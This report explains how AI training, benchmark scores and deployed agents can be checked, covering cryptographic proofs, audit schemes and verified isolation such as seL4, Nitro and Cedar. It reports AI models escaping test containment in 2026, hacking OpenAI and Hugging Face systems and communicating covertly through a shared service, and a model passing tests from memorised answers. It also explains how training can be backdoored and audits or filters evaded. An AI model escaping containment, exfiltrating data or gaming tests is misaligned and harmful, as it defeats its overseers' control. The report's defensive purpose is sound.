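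### From a score to a claim about ability

Drawing a conclusion from a model's score is partly mathematical. If an evaluation uses 500 problems drawn independently at random from a large population, the model's score is, with 95% confidence, within about 6 percentage points of its success rate on the whole population. This is a standard theorem that one could check in Lean.

Its assumption is much harder to satisfy. The SWE-bench problems come from 12 popular Python projects and are not a random sample of the work that engineers do. The projects are also public, so models may have trained on the answers. In its February audit, OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks.

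GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it used the parameter because it remembered it from the release notes of Django, the project concerned. The tests passed, so even a harness proved correct would have counted this as a success at fixing bugs.

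## Proving that a training run or an answer followed its declared procedure

When a company publishes a benchmark score, outsiders can't see which model it tested or whether it used the harness it proved correct. A proof about the harness's code doesn't show that the company ran that code. Similarly, TrainVerify can verify the execution plan for a training run, but not that the cluster followed the plan.

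Companies have reasons to deviate from the procedures they declare, and their customers see only the result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a provider may serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises, a fine-tuning service may skip some of the customer's data, and a trainer may leave out privacy steps it promised.

Evidence that a run followed its declared procedure doesn't replace a proof that the code is correct. If the developers of GLM-5.3-Flash had declared their faulty loss mask as part of the procedure, they could have truthfully shown that every step followed that procedure.

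Most such evidence relies on a commitment made beforehand that fixes the model or data, because otherwise the company could decide afterwards which model or data the evidence is about. A common kind of commitment is the Merkle root. Software hashes each piece of the data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root can check that a piece belongs to the data by using only a few more hashes, about 20 for a million pieces and 21 for two million. The evidence itself can come from trusted hardware, from someone who repeats part of the computation, or from a cryptographic proof.

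### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs a statement containing this hash. The program can add hashes of its input and output to the statement. The signing key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer certifies it. The customer's checker only has to verify the signatures and compare the program's hash with the expected one.

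This method is fast and the checker is tiny, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's firmware and the isolation. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign statements about runs that never happened. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that AI workloads in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the processor's internals or the host machine.

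Attestation and formal verification complement each other because a hash identifies a program but does not show that it is correct. If the hash belongs to a harness with a machine-checked proof, the signed statement links the proof to an actual run. The statement does not cover work that the harness sends to a GPU, unless the GPU has its own trusted environment.

### Replaying some of the steps

An auditor can also repeat the computation. Repeating a whole training run takes as much computation as the original run, so the trainer commits to the model's state after every step, and the auditor replays randomly selected steps. Each replay starts from the committed state before the step and should end at the committed state after it.

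Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability 0.01. The chance of missing all k false steps is 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.99 for one false step, 0.37 for 100 and about 0.00004 for 1,000. A trainer who skips a tenth of 10,000 steps to save money will almost certainly fail the audit, but one who needs only a single false step, perhaps to plant a backdoor, will almost certainly pass. These probabilities assume that the trainer doesn't know in advance which steps the auditor will pick.

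The auditor doesn't have to trust the trainer or a chip maker, but the checker is large because it contains all the software that runs a training step, including any bugs in that software.

A much smaller checker can settle a dispute between two complete runs. Suppose two companies train the same model for 10,000 steps and end with different weights. A referee asks both for their commitments at step 5,000. If these match, the runs diverged later; otherwise, they had already diverged. By halving the remaining range each time, the referee finds the first disputed step after about 14 such questions. The same search within that step finds the first disputed operation, which is the only one the referee recomputes. This method exposes even a single false step. As Xia and colleagues note, it requires only one honest provider among several, but somebody has to pay for the second run.

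### Training Witnesses

Sampled replay can require a lot of storage. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records intermediate values during fine-tuning and later re-executes randomly chosen parts of the run in trusted hardware. It adds 11–36% overhead to training and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, stores 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a sketch of the weights instead of storing them. Their software multiplies each weight matrix by fixed random directions and keeps a hash of the result. For example, the weights (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5. Changing the first weight to 3.1 gives 5.06, which reveals the change. The weights (3.8, 3.4) also give 5, but a trainer would have to change both weights to produce them. Liu and Sharma prove that, in general, a change that leaves the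 sketch the same must alter more than a few weights.

For every training step, the software writes a record with sketches of the weights before and after, hashes of the optimiser's stored values, and a hash of the training batch. Each record is signed and includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old record breaks the chain. If someone changes the weights between two steps, the sketch after the first step normally won't match the sketch before the second. A false step can still have sketches that match those of the steps before and after it, so the trainer's machine also replays about 1% of the steps while their data is in memory. The verifier reads the finished chain using one processor core and little memory, and can query it to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

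On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split over two GPUs, this took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead is lowest in such split runs because the software can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other. By replaying 1% of steps, the system detected nearly all attacks that substituted, added or removed enough text to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run. An attacker who could fit it all into one batch would need only one false step, and there would be a 99% chance that the system didn't replay it.

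The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine. In the security proof, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure link between this program and the software around it. The fast version uses an obfuscated program instead, and they assume the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it undetected. A trainer who did extract its secrets might be able to sign a flawless chain for a run that never happened. The theorem therefore rests on different assumptions from the fast version's 1.19 figure.

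### Replays that don't match exactly

Comparing hashes works only if an honest replay returns exactly the same bits, and different GPUs often round differently. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by recording how the first machine rounded in close cases. Su and colleagues instead allow small differences. They run the declared training on several types of GPU, measure how far the gradients differ, and set a limit from these measurements. If the gradients in a later replay differ from the trainer's by more than this limit, the trainer fails the audit.

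Their scheme is optimistic, meaning a result stands unless a check fails. The trainer pays a deposit and posts commitments on a blockchain. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals of up to 2,000 steps, and the trainer loses the deposit if a check fails. The trainer needs to keep only the states at the ends of the intervals. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the scheme added 14.3% to the computation for one language model.

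Su and colleagues tested the scheme on dropped batches, outdated gradients, reduced precision and altered data, and it detected every case. With fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest replays.

A trainer who knows the limit can stay just inside it, nudging each gradient in a direction that changes the model's answer to a few chosen inputs. Su and colleagues also tested attacks of this kind. None succeeded against their scheme, while at least one succeeded against each of three earlier methods. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such attack could succeed, and the scheme isn't meant to catch deviations that barely affect the gradient. It also requires an honest majority on the committee and doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's stored values.

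### A zero-knowledge proof of one layer

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company that ran the model, called the prover, show that it knows weights that match a published commitment and produce the stated output. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights and doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust a chip.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs for whole language models out of three parts. The same parts work for a small layer that multiplies the inputs x = (1, 2) by the secret weights w = (3, 4), adds the products to get 11, and applies a ReLU. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a very large prime p, so the prover first has to round the model's weights to integers on a fixed scale.

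The prover starts by committing to the weights. Everyone uses the same public elements g₁, g₂ and h of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows any relation between them. The prover picks a secret random number ρ and publishes

C = 3g₁ + 4g₂ + ρh.

The random term hides the weights. To claim later that C stands for other weights, the prover would have to find a relation between g₁, g₂ and h, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

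Next, a method called sumcheck proves that the products add up to 11. The prover turns each list into a straight line that passes through its entries at t = 0 and t = 1, so the inputs become 1 + t and the weights become 3 + t. The product of the two lines is

g(t) = (1 + t)(3 + t) = 3 + 4t + t².

The prover sends g to the verifier, who checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. The verifier then picks a random t, say 5, and checks that g(5), which is 48, equals the product of the two lines at that point. The input line gives 6, which the verifier can calculate. The weight line gives 8, which the prover supplies with a short proof that it agrees with C. (In the full protocol, random terms mask these messages, which would otherwise leak information about the weights.)

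A prover who claims a total of 12 has to send a different polynomial, such as 3 + 5t + t². At t = 5 this gives 53 instead of 48. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, and t can take any of p values, so the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/p. In zkLLMPoT, p is about 2²⁵⁵.

For 4,096 inputs, the prover and verifier repeat this for 12 rounds, halving the lists each time. A matrix product Y = XW has many such sums, so the verifier picks a random combination of Y's rows and columns and checks the single resulting sum. Freivalds' test uses randomness in a similar way, but its checker must read every matrix, whereas this verifier never sees W.

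Sumcheck handles only additions and multiplications. For the ReLU, the verifier builds a table of all permitted pairs of input and output, such as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (11, 11), and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The verifier picks random numbers r and β, and each pair (a, b) becomes the single number a + rb. Let sᵢ be these numbers for the pairs the prover used, let tⱼ be the numbers for the table, and let mⱼ count how often the prover used entry j. Then

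Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

A false pair such as (11, 12) adds a fraction to the left side that makes the two sides unequal, except for very unlikely values of r and β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove the equation. The verifier has to build the table itself because the table defines the function, and a prover who chose it could substitute a different function.

In a full model, each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the proof of the previous layer has to justify the one value of the input line that the check at t = 5 needed. The proof works backwards until it reaches the model's input text, which the verifier has. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, this takes up to 1,926 separate arguments. Liang and colleagues calculate that the verifier's random choices let a false claim through with probability below 2⁻²⁰⁹. The cryptographic assumptions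 give a weaker guarantee, which raises the overall bound to about 2⁻¹²⁷.

To accept a proof, the verifier has to trust only the mathematics, the cryptographic assumptions and its own short program, not any person or chip. But a dishonest provider can still choose which weights to commit to. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the provider keeps the declared architecture and number of parameters but picks weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, so customers also need evidence that the committed weights are those of the model they were promised.

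### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues published a survey of costs in November 2026. A system called zkLLM takes just under 15 minutes on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes.

Proving a training run takes far more computation than proving a single answer, because training has many steps and each one adds a backward pass and an update. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduces Kaizen, which lets the trainer keep adding steps without fixing their number in advance. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

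VeriLoRA handles larger models by proving only low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, its developers report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as running the step without a proof. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 14 to 29 days on one GPU, while the fine-tuning itself would take roughly 20 to 40 minutes. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving the steps took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running them.

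The arithmetic is one reason for the gap. GPUs are built for fast 16-bit multiplication, while many of these proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. VeriLoRA allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory over one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

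Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, but some slowed it down, and the total time for one layer only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Attestable, a company, reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. That is about 20 times zkLLM's rate, with a larger model but a newer GPU. The figure, which doesn't cover training, comes from the company's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed. If it is accurate, proving a model's answers may soon be practical for some uses.

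### Proving the result instead of the steps

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe existing protocols as proving the entire training process, and they propose basing the proof on how close the model is to the optimum instead. The loss x² + x shows why this can take less computation. Its gradient is 2x + 1, which changes by 2 per unit of distance. At x = −0.49 the gradient is 0.02, so the minimum is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 away, and one gradient is enough to prove this however many steps the training took. For a deep network, however, a small gradient doesn't show that the weights are near the best possible ones, because the loss can have many flat places.

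zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, proves a score instead. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as the average loss on a text. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The trainer computes the score and proves that the committed checkpoint really achieves it. The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the checkpoint to suit the test.

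Proving time does not depend on the number of training steps. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. They calculated these times by adding up results from tests of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer. Even at 131 seconds each, proving 500 test texts one after another would take about 18 hours.

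Proving a score doesn't show how the trainer achieved it. The trainer may have used stolen data. If the auditor takes the test questions from a public benchmark, the trainer may also have trained on them before committing. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, while users may get the floating-point version. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

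A score can't show that training was private, because that depends on the noise added during the run. A trainer who promised differential privacy may want to skip the noise because it usually makes the model worse. VeriDP proves that each step clipped every example's gradient and added the declared noise. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters, and that memory is the main limit. At 8.5 seconds, one pass through 60,000 examples would take about six days. The privacy accounting still needs its own proof, and the trainer must not be able to choose the random numbers, because they could then pick noise close to zero.

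### Proofs for frontier training

Governments have used the total computation in a training run to decide which models need extra rules. The EU's threshold is about 10²⁵ operations, but regulators depend on developers to report the total. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could check these reports. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and propose a design that they think would add only 2–10%.

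The design avoids most of the computational overhead by combining proofs with sampled replay. The trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the training step. During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays per layer at every step. The auditor also places devices on the network cables to hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent records of a run that never happened. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer runs it again and proves that randomly chosen entries follow from the committed values.

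Checking 4,605 randomly chosen entries of an array will almost certainly catch an error that affects 1% of the array, since the chance of missing it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same check misses the error 63% of the time.

This system would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, unlike the systems that round a model to integers. It could also keep the model's architecture secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

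The design depends on several conditions:

- Replays must match bit for bit. On a 7-billion-parameter model, enforcing this slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. Tensor parallelism is harder, because the existing deterministic settings lose 64–89% of the communication bandwidth between GPUs.
- The trainer must store past weights or be able to recreate them exactly. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.
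- The network devices can't see traffic between GPUs in the same machine.
- The model must be dense, and the proof covers only pretraining. This excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, and all reinforcement learning.

The total overhead and the 36 months that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for a working proof of concept are both estimates. They list 13 open problems and consider a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation the riskiest because, they say, nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million parameters. Kaizen had already demonstrated one for 10 million, so they presumably mean a proof with floating-point arithmetic. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, which fits its contents better.

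*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes using network devices and random samples from committed records. Computers with no outside connection would check the samples, and zero-knowledge proofs would come later, only if they mature. That order seems more realistic at present, given how much computation proofs of training require. In either design, a developer could still do a second, undeclared run in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about.

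### Verifying the verifiers

The guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof hold only if the software implements the protocol correctly. When Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM, it rejected damaged inputs and intermediate values but accepted proofs after the researchers had changed the model's weights, because the code never tied the values of the weights to the claim it was proving. Honest runs still passed, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the flaw.

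A similar fault can occur in the circuit, which is the set of equations that stands for the computation. A programmer might express y = ReLU(x) as

y(y − x) = 0,

because the right answer is always either 0 or x. For x = 5, though, this accepts y = 0 as well as y = 5, so a cheating prover could switch off any neuron. The circuit also needs to require that y is at least 0 and at least x. An SMT solver would find the bad case immediately, and a proof assistant could establish for all x and y that the corrected circuit accepts only the ReLU.

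Researchers have verified some of the foundations with proof assistants. In 2024, Azucena Garvía Bosshard, Jonathan Bootle and Christoph Sprenger used Isabelle to prove that the sumcheck protocol is sound and complete. In 2022, Jeremy Avigad and colleagues used Lean to verify the equations used in proofs for Cairo, a virtual processor designed for cryptographic proofs of computation. But Liang and colleagues' soundness proof for zkLLMPoT was written by hand, as was the faulty argument in TrainVerify's preprint.

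As with other certificates, nobody needs to verify the program that produces the proof. That program contains most of the code and nearly all the GPU programming, while the verifier and the circuit are much smaller. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, the circuits consist of eight types of operation, including a floating-point multiplication and addition, a table lookup and a square root. Each operation has an exact specification, so they are good candidates for a verified core. The proofs would still rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any cheat to solve, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

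## Isolation and access control for running models

Proving which model produced an answer doesn't limit what the model does next. An AI agent is a model that can run programs and call other software, so it could delete a database or send private files out of a company. Nobody can yet prove that a language model won't try to do this, but engineers can prove limits on what it can reach, and these limits hold whatever the model computes.

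An operating system treats a model with 671 billion parameters like any other process that requests memory, files and network connections. The model itself needs no specification or proof, because a theorem about how the system handles requests can cover every possible process, just as a checker's soundness theorem covers every possible certificate.

### Defining isolation

Isolation has two main parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a process can't change data without permission. Let s(x) be the content of memory location x when the system is in state s. If a process takes the system from state s to state s′, integrity requires that

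s′(x) = s(x) for every x that the process may not write.

Confidentiality is harder to define because reading a secret needn't change anything in memory. The usual definition, noninterference, requires that if two system states are indistinguishable to an observer, they remain so after any step. Two states are indistinguishable if everything the observer may read is the same in both.

Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with machines that have one public and one private register. Suppose machines A and B both hold 0 in the public register, but A holds 0 in the private register and B holds 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell A from B. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one is 1. A still shows 0 but B shows 1, so the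 observer has learned the private value.

Authorisation means allowing or denying a single request according to rules about who can do what to which object. It protects the object only if every action on it has to pass through the component that applies the rules. Isolation can ensure this, because a process with no direct access to the disk has to go through that component to open a file.

### The seL4 microkernel

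The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary process, including file systems, network software and device drivers. It divides memory and processor time between processes and passes messages between them. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas Linux has more than 40 million.

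A process on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that identifies the object and the permitted actions. The kernel stores the tokens, so processes can't forge them. If an engineer gave an agent's process capabilities only for its own memory and for sending messages to a gate, the process couldn't even refer to the disk.

The proofs link the machine code that runs on the processor to the security properties. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes three main steps, each of which shows that one set of behaviours lies inside another:

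machine code ⊆ C code ⊆ specification ⊆ behaviours that respect integrity.

The specification states what each kernel call does. The machine code never makes an unauthorised change, because it can do only what the specification allows and the specification allows no such change. Automatic tools prove the step from C to machine code by translation validation, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The other steps are proofs in Isabelle.

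Confidentiality doesn't carry over from a specification to its implementation this easily, because it compares two behaviours. If a specification lets a call return either 0 or 1, code that returns a secret bit meets the specification but leaks the secret. A confidentiality proof therefore has to rule out choices the specification leaves open wherever they could carry a secret. According to Heiser, seL4's proofs of confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to the implementation. Availability means that one application can't interfere with another's access to resources.

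These theorems hold only if the system is configured suitably. Components that should be isolated must not have write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs on a fixed timetable, and not between threads in the same domain. On some platforms, a verified program configures the system from a description of who may access what, but people still have to write that description.

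The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that in 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to find 948 flaws in Linux that let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. The comparison is a little unfair, since seL4 does much less than Linux and a complete system also needs drivers and file systems, which may have bugs. But on seL4, a bug in a file system gives an attacker access only to what that file system could already reach.

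### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved.

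Some of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two faults that affected verified versions of the kernel. One let a process with enough permissions crash the whole system through a cache operation, and the other could let one thread overwrite a processor register that belonged to another. Neither fault contradicts the proofs, which had assumed that cache maintenance and switching between threads were correct.

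The same release fixed a more serious fault in an unverified version for x86 processors. The fault allowed a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it to together take control of the kernel. Version 17.0.0 later fixed more problems in code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the problems.

seL4's proofs also don't cover most servers. They apply to a single processor core, and how much they establish depends on the type of processor. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was completed only in 2026. For x86, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but no security proofs. The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud platform based on seL4, and aims to prove that it isolates customers from one another on ordinary server hardware.

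### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already uses verified isolation in its data centres. Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer. AWS's hypervisor also does scheduling, device handling and other work, which makes it hard to verify, so AWS moved the part that enforces isolation into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor no longer has direct access to customers' data and must instead send the engine a request, known as a hypercall.

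AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the engine's most important job is to control the tables that translate each virtual machine's memory addresses into physical ones. If the hypervisor tries to give machine B a page of private memory that machine A is still using, the engine must refuse. Once A has released the page, the engine must erase it before B gets it, so that B can't read what A left there. The proofs establish that the engine always erases memory before reuse.

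AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and verified it in Isabelle. For each verified hypercall, a contract states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. For example, if a running virtual processor requests to be switched on, the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn" and leaves everything else unchanged. A test could easily confirm the error message, but confirming that nothing else changed takes a proof. The proofs also show that the code has no memory errors and never stops with a runtime error. A separate proof based on noninterference covers confidentiality and integrity.

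AWS has formally verified only part of the Nitro hypervisor, although Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". Most of the hypervisor lies outside the Isolation Engine and has no such proof. Within the engine, the proofs so far cover the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the Rust compiler is correct, whereas seL4's proofs extend to the machine code on some platforms. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, so outsiders could check whether AWS's summaries describe the theorems accurately.

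The engine runs on every AWS server with a Graviton5 processor, and customers can't turn it off. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and neither Saidi nor Amazon Science mentions GPU servers. The engine could still be useful for AI agents. The model can run on a GPU server elsewhere while the commands it writes, which carry out actions such as deleting files or opening connections, run in a virtual machine on Graviton5.

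### Cedar and a rule for one folder

A virtual machine with no connections is very secure, but an agent inside it can't do much. Once the agent has tools, something has to decide which calls to allow. Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing such rules. This one lets an agent read the files in one folder:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"summariser",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"reports"
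);
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Suppose the only rule permits an agent to read files in a folder. Cedar allows the agent to read a file there, but denies a request to write to the same file because no rule permits writing. Adding a forbid rule for a file of salaries in that folder would block access to the file, even though the permit rule still matches requests to read it.

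AWS used Lean to prove theorems about a model of Cedar. A talk by luxas.dev lists five: no request is allowed without a matching permit rule, forbid rules override permit rules, the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, every decision finishes, and Cedar's validator is sound.

*Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. This is harmless for a permit rule, because the request is more likely to be denied, but it can be dangerous for a forbid rule. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from reading any file whose secrecy level is above 3, and someone forgets to give one file a level. The rule causes an error on that file, so Cedar ignores the rule and the agent can read a file that may be highly secret. Cedar's validator compares the rules with a description of the data and flags those that might fail in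 this way, but someone has to run it and keep the description accurate.

The proofs cover the Lean model, which has about 1,600 lines, but applications use about 11,600 lines of Rust that nobody has proved correct. As part of releasing a new version, AWS generates millions of random rules, data and requests, and checks that both programs return the same result. According to Lean's developers, the model takes about 5 microseconds per test, or about five seconds for a million tests.

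Random tests can miss a rare disagreement that an agent trying to get past the gate might find, so they provide weaker evidence than seL4's proof about its C code. AWS chose a different method for the engine that authorises requests to its own cloud services. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, the engineers wrote the engine in Dafny, compiled it to Java, and compared its behaviour with about 10¹⁵ samples from production. The running program can then differ from the proved one only through compilation, so the compiler has to be trusted.

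To use Cedar with an agent, a programmer puts a check in front of every tool call, in the same way that AWS (2024) recommends for ordinary applications:

```
if not is_authorized(request):
    return 'AccessDenied'
```

Cedar's theorems don't show that the programmer included this check everywhere it is needed, or that the request accurately describes what the tool will do. If a tool runs any command the agent writes, Cedar receives only a request to run a command, and that command could write to any folder on the disk. The rule for the reports folder works only if the tools permitted to read can do nothing else, and if isolation blocks every other way to reach the files.

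### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

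In OpenAI's case, the isolation relied on the false assumption that a shared service the agents could reach from the test environment gave them no route to anything else. OpenAI's technical report attributes their escape to a previously unknown vulnerability in the service. The agents had already used the service in May to communicate with one another, which OpenAI hadn't expected, and the company now says that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

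This differs from a kernel fault, in which a process does something the kernel's rules forbid, such as writing to memory without permission. seL4's proofs rule out such faults under their assumptions. OpenAI's agents had permission to contact the shared service, so a verified kernel would have delivered their messages as specified. The mistake was letting them contact a service that was connected to other systems and might have bugs.

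Engineers can check for this mistake without knowing about any particular bug. They draw each component as a point, with an arrow to every component it can send data to. A checker starts at the agent and follows all the arrows, passing through every component that has no proof that it blocks the agent's data. For the arrangement

agent → shared service → internet,

the checker reaches the internet and rejects the configuration. To pass, the engineers would have to cut one of the arrows or put a small verified filter between the service and the internet. This is strict, and it would reject many convenient arrangements whose services happen to have no bugs. For tests that set out to measure how well a model can break into systems, that seems a reasonable price.

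The checker would be short and easy to prove correct. Ensuring that the drawing is complete is hard, because the checker can't follow a connection that nobody recorded. On a single seL4 machine, the capabilities fully list the permitted channels. A data centre has no equivalent list, since its connections depend on settings in many switches, firewalls and servers. The rules at a gate are easier to examine. AWS has built verified tools in Lean that translate Cedar rules into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can then look for any request that the rules allow by mistake, such as a write outside the reports folder.

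### GPUs, side channels and networks

GPUs can read and write a computer's main memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make a GPU overwrite the kernel, so seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly. An IOMMU is hardware that can restrict which addresses a device can reach. Heiser describes running an ordinary Linux driver in its own virtual machine, with an IOMMU to confine the device. But none of seL4's verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account, so a GPU server built this way would still depend on unproved code to confine the GPU.

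Verifying the code that sets up the IOMMU looks much more realistic than verifying a GPU driver, because the setup code is far smaller. A correct IOMMU setup would protect the rest of the machine from the GPU, but it wouldn't isolate two jobs that share one GPU. That also depends on the driver, the firmware and the GPU itself. An operator can avoid part of the problem by giving each job a whole GPU and erasing the GPU's memory between jobs.

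A side channel leaks information through something the system's designers didn't intend for communication, such as timing. If two isolated processes share a cache, one can slow down the other's memory accesses, and the pattern of fast and slow accesses can carry a message. seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't rule this out, because its hardware model leaves out timing. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison still listed a proof that seL4's new mechanisms close these channels among the next steps. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS reduces the risk by limiting how far customers share critical hardware, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't formally prove that the channels are closed.

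The risk from a side channel depends on the size of the secret. At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in under three seconds, while the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B would take about 2,000 years. An operator worried about timing side channels should therefore keep keys and passwords off any machine that an agent shares, and can worry less about the model's weights.

Network connections leak data much faster, and a proof about one machine doesn't cover what happens to data after it leaves. A gate can restrict an agent to a single website, but the agent can still do anything the site allows visitors to do, and it can hide a secret in an ordinary-looking search query. Rules that filter by address can't catch this, because the site's address is allowed.

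All these proofs also assume that the chip runs the intended software. Many chips have a root of trust, a small component that checks other software before it runs and that attestation also relies on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model reviewing source code found a flaw in one root of trust, Caliptra. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware after an update.

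## The cost of writing and maintaining the proofs

seL4's engineers spent two person-years designing the kernel, then wrote its first C version in two weeks. According to slides by Heiser (2009), proving the kernel correct took 12 person-years, and building tools and libraries of proofs took another ten. The whole project took about 25 person-years.

Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,500 lines of code took about 11 person-years and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof, according to Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. That is a little over two hours of work and 19 lines of proof for each line of code. People often cite 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, but those totals include work beyond verifying the kernel itself and proof that software generated.

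CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces keeps the meaning of the source program. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) puts the effort at 50,000 lines of Rocq and four person-years. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy) describes using Rocq both to write the compiler and to prove it correct, so the 50,000 lines probably include the compiler itself. The usual later figures are about 100,000 lines and six person-years for a compiler of roughly 10,000 lines, or about ten lines of proof per line of code.

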